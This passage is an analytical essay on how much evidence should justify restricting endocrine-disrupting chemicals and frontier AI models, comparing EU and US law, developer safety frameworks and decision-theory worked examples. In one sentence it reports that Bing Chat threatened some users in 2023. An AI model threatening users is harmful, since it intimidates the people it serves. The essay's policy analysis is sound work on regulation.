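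If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should act once harm is more likely than not. If leaving a harmful chemical in use is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a 10 per cent probability of harm is enough. Research can change the probability of harm and estimate how many people would fall ill, but it can't establish how many cases of infertility are as bad as the loss of a cheap can lining, so the standard is partly a value judgement.

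In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argues that value judgements enter research long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Toxicologists who test dioxins, a group of pollutants, have to choose a level of statistical significance. A strict level produces fewer false positives, which lead to overregulation, but more false negatives, which lead to underregulation. Only a better experiment reduces both kinds of error, and a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million when Douglas wrote.

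For example, pathologists have repeatedly examined slides of female rats' livers from a dioxin study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They re-examined the slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after their count. Douglas points out that hiding the dose from the pathologists could not fully solve the problem, because the livers of rats on higher doses showed obvious signs of poisoning.

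The slides show that scientists have to make uncertain calls with predictable consequences. Douglas's conclusion that they should consider those consequences when making the calls is harder to accept. If a pathologist counts doubtful growths as cancer because underregulation would be worse than overregulation, and a regulator then adds a safety factor for the same reason, they apply the same caution twice without anyone having decided to do so.

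MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends the older division of labour. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can attach probabilities to them and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already answered a version of this by arguing that stating a probability of 70 per cent means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. MacGillivray is unpersuaded by this kind of answer, because scientists can also report their confidence in the estimate. Where they must choose a model or a parameter, they can try several and show how much the choice affects the result. Value judgements then go into an explicit decision rule, where other people can see them.

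MacGillivray seems right about where the values should go, although a pathologist with an ambiguous slide still has to record a finding. MacGillivray accepts that agencies could weigh the consequences of error when they set default rules for such cases, which is very close to what the Society wants. The Society also wants agencies to define the level of evidence with "public health stakeholders". But if the standard depends on the consequences of both mistakes, agencies should also consult the people who would lose a useful product, so that their values count too.

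### What the European Union requires

After the long dispute between toxicologists and endocrinologists, the European Union put a standard into law. Its criteria for biocides have applied since 7 June 2018 to all new and pending applications, according to the European Commission's *Revised draft criteria published*. Similar criteria for pesticides followed that October. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018), an ingredient counts as an endocrine disruptor for humans if it meets three conditions:

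1. It has an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring.
2. It alters the function of the endocrine system.
3. The adverse effect is a consequence of that alteration.

The definition of an adverse effect includes a reduced capacity to cope with further stress and a greater susceptibility to other influences, so the effect need not be a disease. Officials weigh all the relevant studies, positive and negative. They can establish the third condition by showing that the link is biologically plausible, but they disregard harm that merely follows from general poisoning.

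The burden of proof shifts once there is evidence of harm, which can come from animals alone. The substance then counts as a disruptor for humans unless there is evidence "demonstrating" that the effect is not relevant to them. The toxicology editors objected to this presumption in 2013, but the criteria include it. The Endocrine Society did not get the rule it wanted either, because its 2012 principles would have presumed harm from interference with a hormone, even without any sick animals. European pesticide law requires a company to show that its product is safe, so in practice the applicant pays for most of the studies. An ingredient that meets the criteria for a disruptor can stay on the market only in narrow cases, for example where people's exposure is negligible.

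The second condition could cause long delays if officials read it strictly. A chemical may clearly damage the fertility of rats even though nobody can work out how. *Prediction, Explanation, and Dioxin Biochemistry* makes the general point that, when the biology is very complex, insisting on an explanation amounts to asking for a delay. Accepting a plausible link avoids the worst delays. But the Endocrine Society complains that official tests still cover almost exclusively oestrogens, androgens and thyroid hormones. A chemical that acts through some other hormone might meet all three conditions without any standard test revealing it.

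In 2023 the Union extended the idea to chemicals in general by adding endocrine disruption to the hazards that companies must state on labels. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) divides disruptors into two categories. Category 1 is for known or presumed disruptors. Category 2 is for suspected ones, where there is evidence of all the same elements but it is not convincing enough for Category 1. The wording also differs from the pesticide criteria in ways that make a substance easier to classify:

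| | Pesticide criteria, 2018 | Hazard classes, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on hormones | Alters the function of the endocrine system | Interacts with the endocrine system and so has the potential to alter its function |
| Link with the harm | Biologically plausible | Biologically plausible, with no need for data on the particular substance |
| Evidence that humans are unaffected | Must demonstrate it | Must conclusively demonstrate it |

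The two categories are a sensible response to inductive risk, because weaker evidence leads to a milder consequence. A mixture needs a label if it contains at least 0.1 per cent of a Category 1 disruptor or at least 1 per cent of a Category 2 disruptor. But even Category 2 requires some evidence of an adverse effect in an intact organism, so a chemical that disturbs hormones in a dish and has never been given to an animal would normally belong in neither category.

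The European Commission justified the new classes partly by writing that "it has been proven" that endocrine disruption can lead to diabetes and obesity in humans. That claim is stronger than the conclusion of the Endocrine Society's own 2015 review, which found that the human studies could not yet support a causal inference. The criteria for the new classes don't depend on the claim.

Since 1 November 2026, companies have had to apply the classes to substances that were on sale before May 2025. Palermo (2026), in *New CLP Hazard Classes*, an article from the consultancy Acta Group, explains that a company should record its reasons if it decides that its substance does not meet the criteria. The registration database will no longer accept the default entry "hazard class not assessed". Companies therefore have to explain their decision, but they don't have to run new tests, because they classify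 on the information they have. They can select a lack of data as a reason.

Official classifications bind every supplier but come slowly. By September 2026 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency had used the endocrine classes for the first time, on proposals from national authorities. The substances were resorcinol, which has many uses including cosmetics, and propylparaben (Hencke, *EU empfiehlt neue Einstufungen für bedenkliche Chemikalien*, 2026, written for the campaign group CHEM Trust). The Commission has a faster route for chemicals it has already judged under other laws. In the autumn it consulted on copying them into the common list (Norwegian Environment Agency, *Oppdatering av CLP-forordningen*, 2026). The classes have no force outside Europe yet because the United Nations has not adopted them into its global labelling system (DGUV, *Regulatory provisions*).

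### American rules depend on the use

The United States has no comparable legal test for an endocrine disruptor. The burden of proof depends on how people use the chemical. For example, it differs between BPA in can linings, which the FDA regulates, and BPA in the coating of till receipts, which the EPA regulates.

A company that wants to use a new food additive, including a substance that migrates into food from packaging, must satisfy the FDA that there is "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the additive is not harmful as used. This standard is demanding, but a company can avoid the approval process by concluding that its substance is "generally recognized as safe". Also, once the FDA has authorized a use, critics in practice have to produce the evidence for withdrawing it. In 2012 the agency rejected a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council to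 ban BPA in food packaging, saying the group had not supplied the scientific evidence needed to change the rules.

In the Delaney Clause of 1958, Congress barred the FDA from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of dose. The clause is an unusually clear example of deciding in advance, and Congress soon had reason to regret its rigidity.

Pesticide makers also carry the burden of proof. A 1996 law requires the EPA to find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from residues in food. The same law ordered the agency to set up the two-stage screening programme for endocrine effects. The EPA orders the tests and the manufacturers run them. A positive result in the first stage leads only to more tests, and the final results feed into an ordinary risk assessment. In Europe, by contrast, identifying a pesticide ingredient as a disruptor is normally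 enough to remove it from the market.

The American programme has moved slowly. By 2015 the EPA had first-stage results for 52 chemicals. In 2021 its inspector general found that it still had not completed the testing of all pesticide chemicals that Congress had required 25 years earlier.

Since Congress changed the rules for industrial chemicals in 2016, the EPA must reach a finding on the risk of each new chemical before a company can sell it. For chemicals already in use, the agency still has to establish an "unreasonable risk", although it may no longer consider costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The burden of proof therefore remains on the government for most of the chemicals people encounter.

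### The demand for firm evidence about AI

When California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, no American law specified how much evidence of danger would justify withholding an AI model. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack.

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and several colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their letter's complaint that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of this kind from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and part of his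 objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

The argument in the Lofgren letter has a serious weakness, because a record without disasters is poor evidence of safety when the feared harm is a single disaster. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth. By the formula above, a very large *W* also means that a small probability is enough to justify action. The opponents of SB 1047 could reasonably answer that any estimate of *p* still needs a basis. Otherwise anybody can justify any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

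AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, develops this answer. It argues that risk depends on the confidence of an estimate as well as on the probability and size of the harm, and that restrictions on open models should meet a "minimum threshold of confidence". It says governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost. The article stresses that a mistaken restriction would force businesses and researchers to rent capable AI from a few companies that they cannot inspect.

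This is a better argument than the one in the letter, but the article never states the threshold, which leaves it as vague as the Society's "strong possibility". A legislature could not apply either standard. The article's comparison with groceries also fails. It claims that we would not accept restrictions on them without specific and compelling evidence of harm, but American law requires a company to show that a new food additive is safe before anyone eats it.

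Some of the evidence has changed too. In August 2025 the article could claim that the best models gave attackers "only negligible advantages". Since then, Britain's NCSC has reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, in which attackers have used cheap open models. Ordinary security would stop nearly all of these attacks, so they may not justify a ban on open models. But they show that a government that waits for strong evidence about open models may get it only after the models are widespread.

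### Whether too high a standard hides the risk

Casper and colleagues object that waiting does not by itself produce evidence about AI, because developers decide what to study and what to publish. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because a court may later see the record. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect harms that nobody was required to look for.

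Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of new models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States had fully adopted one.

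To show that calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, they print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the subject. One is from the Lofgren letter. Another is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In the third, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

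The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it proves less than it seems to. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was dismissing evidence that existed. In 2024 there was much less evidence that AI models could help anyone cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the sceptics were wrong. Someone who asked for more evidence about saccharin in 1977 would have sounded just like the tobacco doctor, but would have been right. The FDA proposed to ban the sweetener that year after it caused bladder tumours in rats, as the Delaney Clause seemed to require. Congress blocked the ban and ordered a warning label. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a mechanism that does not apply to people, and the label was dropped in 2000.

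The tobacco case is much better evidence for process rules. Cigarette companies did their own research and withheld damaging results, while their allies told the public that the science was unsettled. A duty to disclose that research would have shortened the argument without anyone first having to agree on a ban.

Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, which seems right. They admit that paperwork and protocols can be a burden, but say major developers have already promised the heaviest measures, such as risk assessments. Even so, a thorough assessment by outsiders before release takes time and skilled people, and the Boston laboratory trial of novices took more than a year. A duty to study also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it, because the EPA's endocrine screening, a process rule meant to produce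 evidence, still hadn't produced most of it after 25 years.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. The AI Frontiers article allows for compulsory third-party evaluations before release if necessary. Casper and colleagues criticize an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose. But the Bommasani article's main claim is that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard if the policy is "highly committal", and Casper and colleagues concede nearly the same about substantive rules. Neither side offers a standard for substantive decisions, such as whether to stop a release.

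### The developers' own thresholds

The leading developers have written such standards for themselves as capability thresholds. They revise these standards often, so the dates matter. The table gives a paraphrase of each company's lower threshold for biological weapons.

| Policy | A model crosses the threshold if it | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 and 2025 versions) | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such a weapon | The company must act as though the model had crossed it |
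| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | An internal safety group decides, and may ask for more research first |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Tests include an early alert, set below the threshold itself |

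Anthropic's rule was the clearest case of a developer having to rule out a danger. The company had to make a positive case that the model was below the threshold or apply the stronger safeguards. In the formula, this sets the required *p* quite low. Under OpenAI's text, the test is whether the model has the capability, which reads more like a requirement to show danger. But in practice OpenAI has also applied its stronger safeguards without definitive evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's approach lies between the two because a test result has to trigger the alert, but can do so before the model is dangerous.

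OpenAI's reference to 2021 greatly affects the result because a fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Martin Casado, an investor whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants regulators to act only on the marginal risk of AI relative to existing computer systems. If "existing" includes last year's models, each new model may add only a little risk, and a long series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single step seeming to matter.

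Once a model has crossed a threshold, all three companies require themselves to show that their safeguards are good enough. But each company chose its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges the result. It can also change the standard once the results are in, which makes setting it in advance much less useful. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise to hold back on its own if its safeguards fell short.

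### What the law now requires of developers

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers.

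These are nearly all process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommend. SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and has no equivalent of the release ban in SB 1047. But it makes voluntary promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives its reasons.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would replace much of the text with rules close to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

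The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and a developer who disagrees has to show why the model is an exception. This works much like the presumption about animal data in the pesticide criteria. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

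A developer that signs the safety chapter of the Code must define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable and leave a margin for error. It may release a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable, and it must send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. This comes closest, of all the rules for AI, to what the Endocrine Society wants for chemicals, because the developer must write down the standard before the results exist. The Commission has been able to impose fines under the Act since August 2026. It can challenge the levels a company has chosen, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies what probability of a catastrophe would be too high.

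## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistaken restriction

The harm from each mistake varies from case to case. If a product is harmful, waiting five years for a study does ten times as much damage as waiting six months. A restriction costs more when manufacturers have to rebuild a production line than when they only postpone a launch. An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences matter.

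### A worked example

Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether a product is harmful, and researchers have begun a study that will settle the question. The regulator can restrict the product now and lift the restriction if the study clears it, or leave the product on sale and restrict it only if the study finds harm. The choice depends on six quantities, with money in millions of dollars:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
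|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the product is harmful | Unknown |
| *H* | Yearly loss if the product is harmful and unrestricted | 100 |
| *C* | Yearly cost of restricting it | 10 |
| *F* | One-off cost of restricting it, such as new machinery | 50 |
| *T* | Years until the study is finished | 5 |
| *L* | Total years under consideration | 10 |

Assume that the study is accurate and the restriction fully effective. The total cost over ten years is then:

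| | Product is harmful | Product is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 150 | 100 |
| Wait for the study | 600 | 0 |

The 600 consists of five years of harm (500), the one-off cost (50) and five years of restriction (50). If the product is harmful, waiting costs 450 more than restricting now. If it is harmless, restricting now costs 100 more than waiting. The regulator should therefore restrict now if *p* × 450 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 100, which is the case when *p* is above 18 per cent. The general rule is to restrict now when

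*p* > (*CT* + *F*) / (*HT* + *F*).

The total number of years, *L*, does not affect the comparison. After the study, the regulator will treat the product the same way whatever it chose earlier, so only the study period and the one-off cost matter.

With a half-year study, the threshold rises to 55 per cent. Waiting to restrict a harmful product would do only 50 of harm, while restricting a harmless one would waste 55, nearly all of it the one-off cost. If *F* is zero, the threshold is *C*/*H*, or 10 per cent, for both studies. A short study is therefore a reason to wait only if imposing the restriction has a cost that lifting it won't recover. For a chemical this cost may be large, because factories have to change their equipment. For an AI model it is probably smallest before release, when no other company has built the model into its products.

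The example also shows how much the research is worth, which economists call the value of information. If *p* is 30 per cent and no study is possible, the cheapest choice is a permanent restriction, which costs 150. With the five-year study, the regulator can restrict now and perhaps lift the restriction later, at an expected cost of 115. The study is therefore worth 35, before subtracting what it costs to carry out. The half-year study is worth about 92, because the regulator can wait for its result before deciding whether to restrict. These values are a strong argument for paying to have the research done quickly.

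### When a release cannot be undone

If a release cannot be undone, as with an open-weight model, a later finding of harm comes too late and the loss continues for all *L* years. The developer or regulator should then hold the product back when

*p* > (*CT* + *F*) / (*HL* − *C*(*L* − *T*)).

The term after the minus sign is the loss from still holding back a model that the study has found harmful. With a half-year study and a ten-year period, the threshold is about 6 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if the product could be withdrawn. The loss from holding back is the same in both cases, but a mistaken release that cannot be withdrawn does ten years of harm instead of half a year.

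Now a longer study raises the threshold, to about 11 per cent for five years, because holding back a harmless product for longer loses more of its benefits. The threshold also depends heavily on how many years of harm a restriction can prevent. If another developer will release an equally capable open model in a year regardless, holding this one back can prevent only a year of harm, and the threshold rises to 58 per cent. Arguments for or against withholding an open model therefore depend on a forecast of what competitors will do.

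Some chemicals are in between. A ban on PFAS would stop new production but wouldn't remove what is already in soil and people's blood.

Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry showed that people who expect to learn more should take stronger measures against irreversible risks. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found this result incomplete. They compared two societies that face the same risk from a substance whose damage depends on how much of it people have consumed over time, where only one society expects scientists to learn more about the risk.

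The society has a reason to postpone its sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary. Gollier and colleagues call this "learn then act". But if it waits, it will have consumed more of the substance by the time any bad news arrives, which is a reason to cut back early, or "act then learn".

Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Expecting better science justifies more precaution now only if people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. In the most common model of preferences, with relative risk aversion *γ* and consumption *x*, prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*x* and absolute risk aversion is *γ*/*x*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is below 1. Economists often assume a higher value, which makes the prospect of better science a reason to take somewhat less precaution now. The worked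 example leaves out this effect because it treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10.

Restrictions can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite the point that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is small cannot quickly undo the investment. In the example, that investment is the one-off cost *F*.

### Studies that miss harm, and evidence from use

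Suppose the five-year study detects real harm only half the time but never gives a false alarm. If *p* was 30 per cent beforehand and the study finds nothing, *p* falls only to about 18 per cent. A regulator that has already restricted the product should keep the restriction, because it has already paid the one-off cost and the threshold is now 10 per cent. A regulator that left the product on sale should leave it there, because restricting it would cost 100 over the remaining five years and prevent an expected loss of only 88. Two careful regulators with the same evidence can therefore end up with opposite rules because only one of them restricted the product before the study.

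This matters for AI because the best experiment on it so far, the Boston trial with novices, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. An official who thought an effect of that size was 30 per cent likely before the trial should still have thought it about 22 per cent likely afterwards.

A restriction can also slow down the research. Suppose the study takes five years if the product is off the market, but two if people are using it and researchers can observe the effects. The threshold for restricting now rises from 18 to 36 per cent. This argument for allowing use is stronger for AI than for EDCs, because investigators can notice misuse of a model within weeks, whereas the harm from a chemical such as DES may take decades to appear. But the evidence is useful only if somebody collects it and can still act on it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release,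 even though its use may produce plenty of evidence.

### What endocrine disruptors may cost

For EDCs, the best-known estimate of *H* is $340 billion a year for the United States, or 2.33 per cent of its economic output in 2010. It comes from Attina, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to endocrine-disrupting chemicals in the USA*. The Endocrine Society helped to fund the work and had assembled the expert panels that supplied its probabilities. The calculation had four steps:

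1. The panels considered 15 links between chemicals and disorders, such as BPA and childhood obesity. They graded the animal and human evidence and agreed on a range for the probability that each link is causal. The low ends of these ranges run from 20 to 70 per cent.
2. The researchers combined measurements of the chemicals in a national sample of Americans with earlier estimates of how strongly each chemical affects health. This gave a number of extra cases.
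3. They multiplied the cases by the cost of each, including medical treatment and lost productivity.
4. They ran 1,000 simulations that allowed for the chance that some links are not causal. The $340 billion is the median result.

Attina and colleagues attribute about $240 billion of the $340 billion total to PBDEs, flame retardants that manufacturers added to furniture foam. They estimate that PBDEs cause the loss of 11 million IQ points and 43,000 cases of intellectual disability a year. They link BPA on its own only to childhood obesity, at a cost of $2.4 billion a year if the link is causal.

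The simulated costs ranged from under $1 billion to $612 billion. There was a 90 per cent chance that the cost was at least $68 billion and a 75 per cent chance that it was at least $303 billion. The gap between those last two figures is roughly the amount that PBDE flame retardants would add. The total therefore depends mainly on whether PBDEs lower children's intelligence, which the single figure of $340 billion doesn't show.

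Attina and colleagues also calculate a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that EDCs contribute to disease. To get this, they multiply together the chances that each of the 15 links is not causal, as if the links were independent. But similar panels judged all of them by the same method, so if that method overrates weak evidence, many of the judgements will be wrong together. Even if the figure were right, it would be of little use to a regulator, who has to decide about a particular chemical, because it means only that at least one of the links is real.

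Toxicologists who reviewed the calculation in 2017, one of whom consulted for the American Chemistry Council, called the costs highly speculative. They said the researchers had assumed causal links without thoroughly weighing the animal and human studies, especially those on flame retardants and pesticides. This objection is not quite fair, because the $340 billion does allow for doubt about causation. But the costs for individual diseases assume the link is certain, and the allowance for doubt is only as reliable as the panels' judgement. Attina and colleagues accept that expert opinion cannot replace solid epidemiological evidence.

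The choice of studies also matters. *Comparison of methods for calculating the health costs of endocrine disrupters*, which deals with the antibacterial chemical triclosan, points out that such results depend on details of the human studies, including the control group and when the samples were taken.

The researchers think the true cost is higher. One of them, Leonardo Trasande, called the calculations the "low end of the scale", according to NYU Langone. The estimate covers fewer than 5 per cent of EDCs and leaves out suffering. These are good reasons to expect more harm from other chemicals, but they don't make the figure for PBDEs any more certain.

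*Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals in Canada* (Malits, Naidu and Trasande, 2022) applies the same 15 links to Canada and estimates a cost of 24.6 billion Canadian dollars. The paper calls this substantially lower than the American figure and the $217 billion estimated for the European Union, but most of the difference is due to Canada's smaller population. The cost per person is roughly $700 in Canada, $1,100 in the United States and $430 in the European Union.

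For a decision, *H* should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. Manufacturers were already phasing out PBDEs when the American estimate appeared, so most of the $340 billion is a poor guide to what regulators could gain by restricting products now on sale. For BPA and childhood obesity, the low end of the panel's range was 20 per cent. At that figure, and if *F* were zero, restricting BPA would be worthwhile at any cost below $480 million a year, counting only childhood obesity. The calculation leaves out the immune effects that led EFSA to lower its limit.

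Attina and colleagues argue that governments should weigh the cost of regulation against the cost of inaction, but they estimate only the cost of inaction. Without *C* and *F*, governments could not determine whether to restrict a chemical even if they knew *H* exactly.

### Which numbers exist for AI

The same inputs for an AI release are a mixture of facts and guesses:

| Input | What people know | What they have to guess |
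|---|---|---|
| Years of study (*T*) | Tests before release take days or weeks, and the Boston trial took over a year | How long a good study of expert attackers would take |
| Yearly cost (*C*) | A developer can estimate its lost sales | What users lose, for example in medical research or defence against cyberattacks |
| One-off cost (*F*) | Probably small before release | The cost of withdrawing a model that other companies rely on |
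| Yearly loss (*H*) | Some losses from cyberattacks | How much of them AI added, and the loss from any biological attack |
| Total years (*L*) | Developers replace models within months | How long copies of an open model will matter |
| Probability (*p*) | Test results and a few trials | Whether a particular model will add to harm in the world |

The hardest quantity to estimate is *H* for a rare catastrophe. If an attack would cost $10 trillion, a model that raises its yearly chance by one in 100,000 causes an expected loss of $100 million a year, the value used in the worked example. A model that raises the chance by one in 1,000 causes an expected loss of $10 billion a year. With *C* at $10 million and no one-off cost, the threshold for restricting the model is 10 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second, and nobody can tell the two cases apart on present evidence.

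This kind of calculation works better for ordinary cyberattacks, because they are frequent and organisations can count their losses. A government could compare attacks before and after a model's release, although it would still have to separate the model's effect from other changes.

### Rules for acting without good probabilities

A simple precautionary rule, which some writers recommend when the numbers are this poor, is harder to follow than it sounds because a precaution against one harm can cause another. From 1975 California required foam-filled furniture to pass an open-flame test as a precaution against fire, and manufacturers found it easiest to pass by adding flame retardants, including PBDEs. If Attina and colleagues are right about the costs of PBDE exposure, this precaution was extremely expensive.

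Flame retardants are a good example of the paralysis that Cass Sunstein sees in strong precaution, which would require them because of the risk of fire and ban them because of their possible effects on hormones. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) argues that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and miss others. Losing something bothers them more than missing an equal gain, so they overlook the benefits that a restriction prevents. They believe that nature is kind, which may be why the plant oestrogens in soy worry shoppers less than BPA does. Dangers that come easily to mind seem larger to them, and they often focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. They also tend to forget the side effects of regulation.

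These habits explain why people apply the principle to only one side, but do not show that any particular restriction is a mistake. Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend heavily to prevent an unlikely disaster.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel tries to defend the principle and finds most earlier defenses inadequate. One popular reply to Sunstein is to apply precaution only to risks supported by a minimum level of evidence. This fails because the risks of a restriction may meet that minimum too. Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government can also do harm by imposing a regulation, so this would count against the regulation as well.

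Steel's own answer is proportionality, which has two parts, consistency and efficiency, according to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. A rule that banned can linings because BPA might plausibly cause serious harm would be inconsistent if unlined cans could plausibly cause serious food poisoning, because it would also recommend against the ban. The regulator must then demand stronger evidence or choose another measure, such as limiting how much BPA gets into the food.

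This answers the objection that precaution contradicts itself, and it is more useful than a general appeal to caution. But much still depends on what counts as plausible and serious, and a regulator that requires slightly more evidence may find that a different measure passes.

Steel describes a narrower approach by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only when four conditions hold: nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that almost any sensible rule would recommend precaution in such an easy case, so Gardiner's approach provides no guidance for harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution,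 and argues that some practices from navigation capture them better. Few decisions about AI would meet the four conditions anyway. Holding back one company's model is not sure to prevent a catastrophe, because a competitor's model could also cause it, and the cost may be large.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, law professor Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI without requiring that precaution be cheap or certain to work. Tokson argues that governments may use maximin whenever a new technology creates "a nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", even if no one can yet measure the risk precisely.

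In the worked example, maximin favours restricting now, because the worst outcome costs 150 if the regulator restricts and 600 if it waits for the five-year study. This would be true even if the probability of harm were one in a million. With the half-year study, the worst outcomes cost 150 and 195, so maximin still favours restricting. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, favours waiting for the half-year study. Under this rule, the regulator chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. Restricting a harmless product would waste 55, while waiting on a harmful one would add 45. Steel points out that writers have proposed both rules as interpretations of the precautionary principle, although they can conflict.

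Tokson avoids the one-in-a-million problem by requiring a nontrivial risk, but judging whether a risk is trivial requires at least a rough probability. Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms. That concession is sensible, but it relies on comparing expected harms and benefits, not on maximin.

For the probability *p*, Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something equivalent from advanced AI. That share is at the upper end of survey results. In a large 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the question. In any case, a forecast about all future AI cannot serve as *p* for the release of one model.

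The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such numbers altogether. Casper and colleagues quote them as arguing that we have "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 10 per cent of the days to which they gave a 10 per cent chance of rain. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid basing commitments on speculative estimates.

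Tokson replies that people can use experience to estimate three probabilities and then multiply them: that researchers will build AI far more capable than humans, that its aims will conflict with ours, and that it would then destroy us. There are loose precedents, such as computers that beat people at chess and species that humans have driven to extinction. But the errors in the estimates multiply too. If each probability might be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent. The 6 per cent threshold for an irreversible release is near the middle of that range.

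Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that these figures are too unreliable to put into a formula. That does not make allowing a release the neutral choice. If the losses from a wrong decision are as large as in the example, a developer that publishes an open-weight model is acting as if the probability of harm were below 6 per cent, even if it refuses to give a number. Their objection is also weaker for cyberattacks, where forecasters can compare predictions with what happened.

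*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a middle position between maximin and expected cost, which is to pay extra but not exclusive attention to worse outcomes, even when people know the probabilities. In a crude version, a regulator might count every dollar of harm from the product twice. The threshold with the half-year study would then fall from 55 to 37 per cent. This is easier to defend than ignoring probabilities, though someone still has to choose the extra weight.

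### Precaution and innovation

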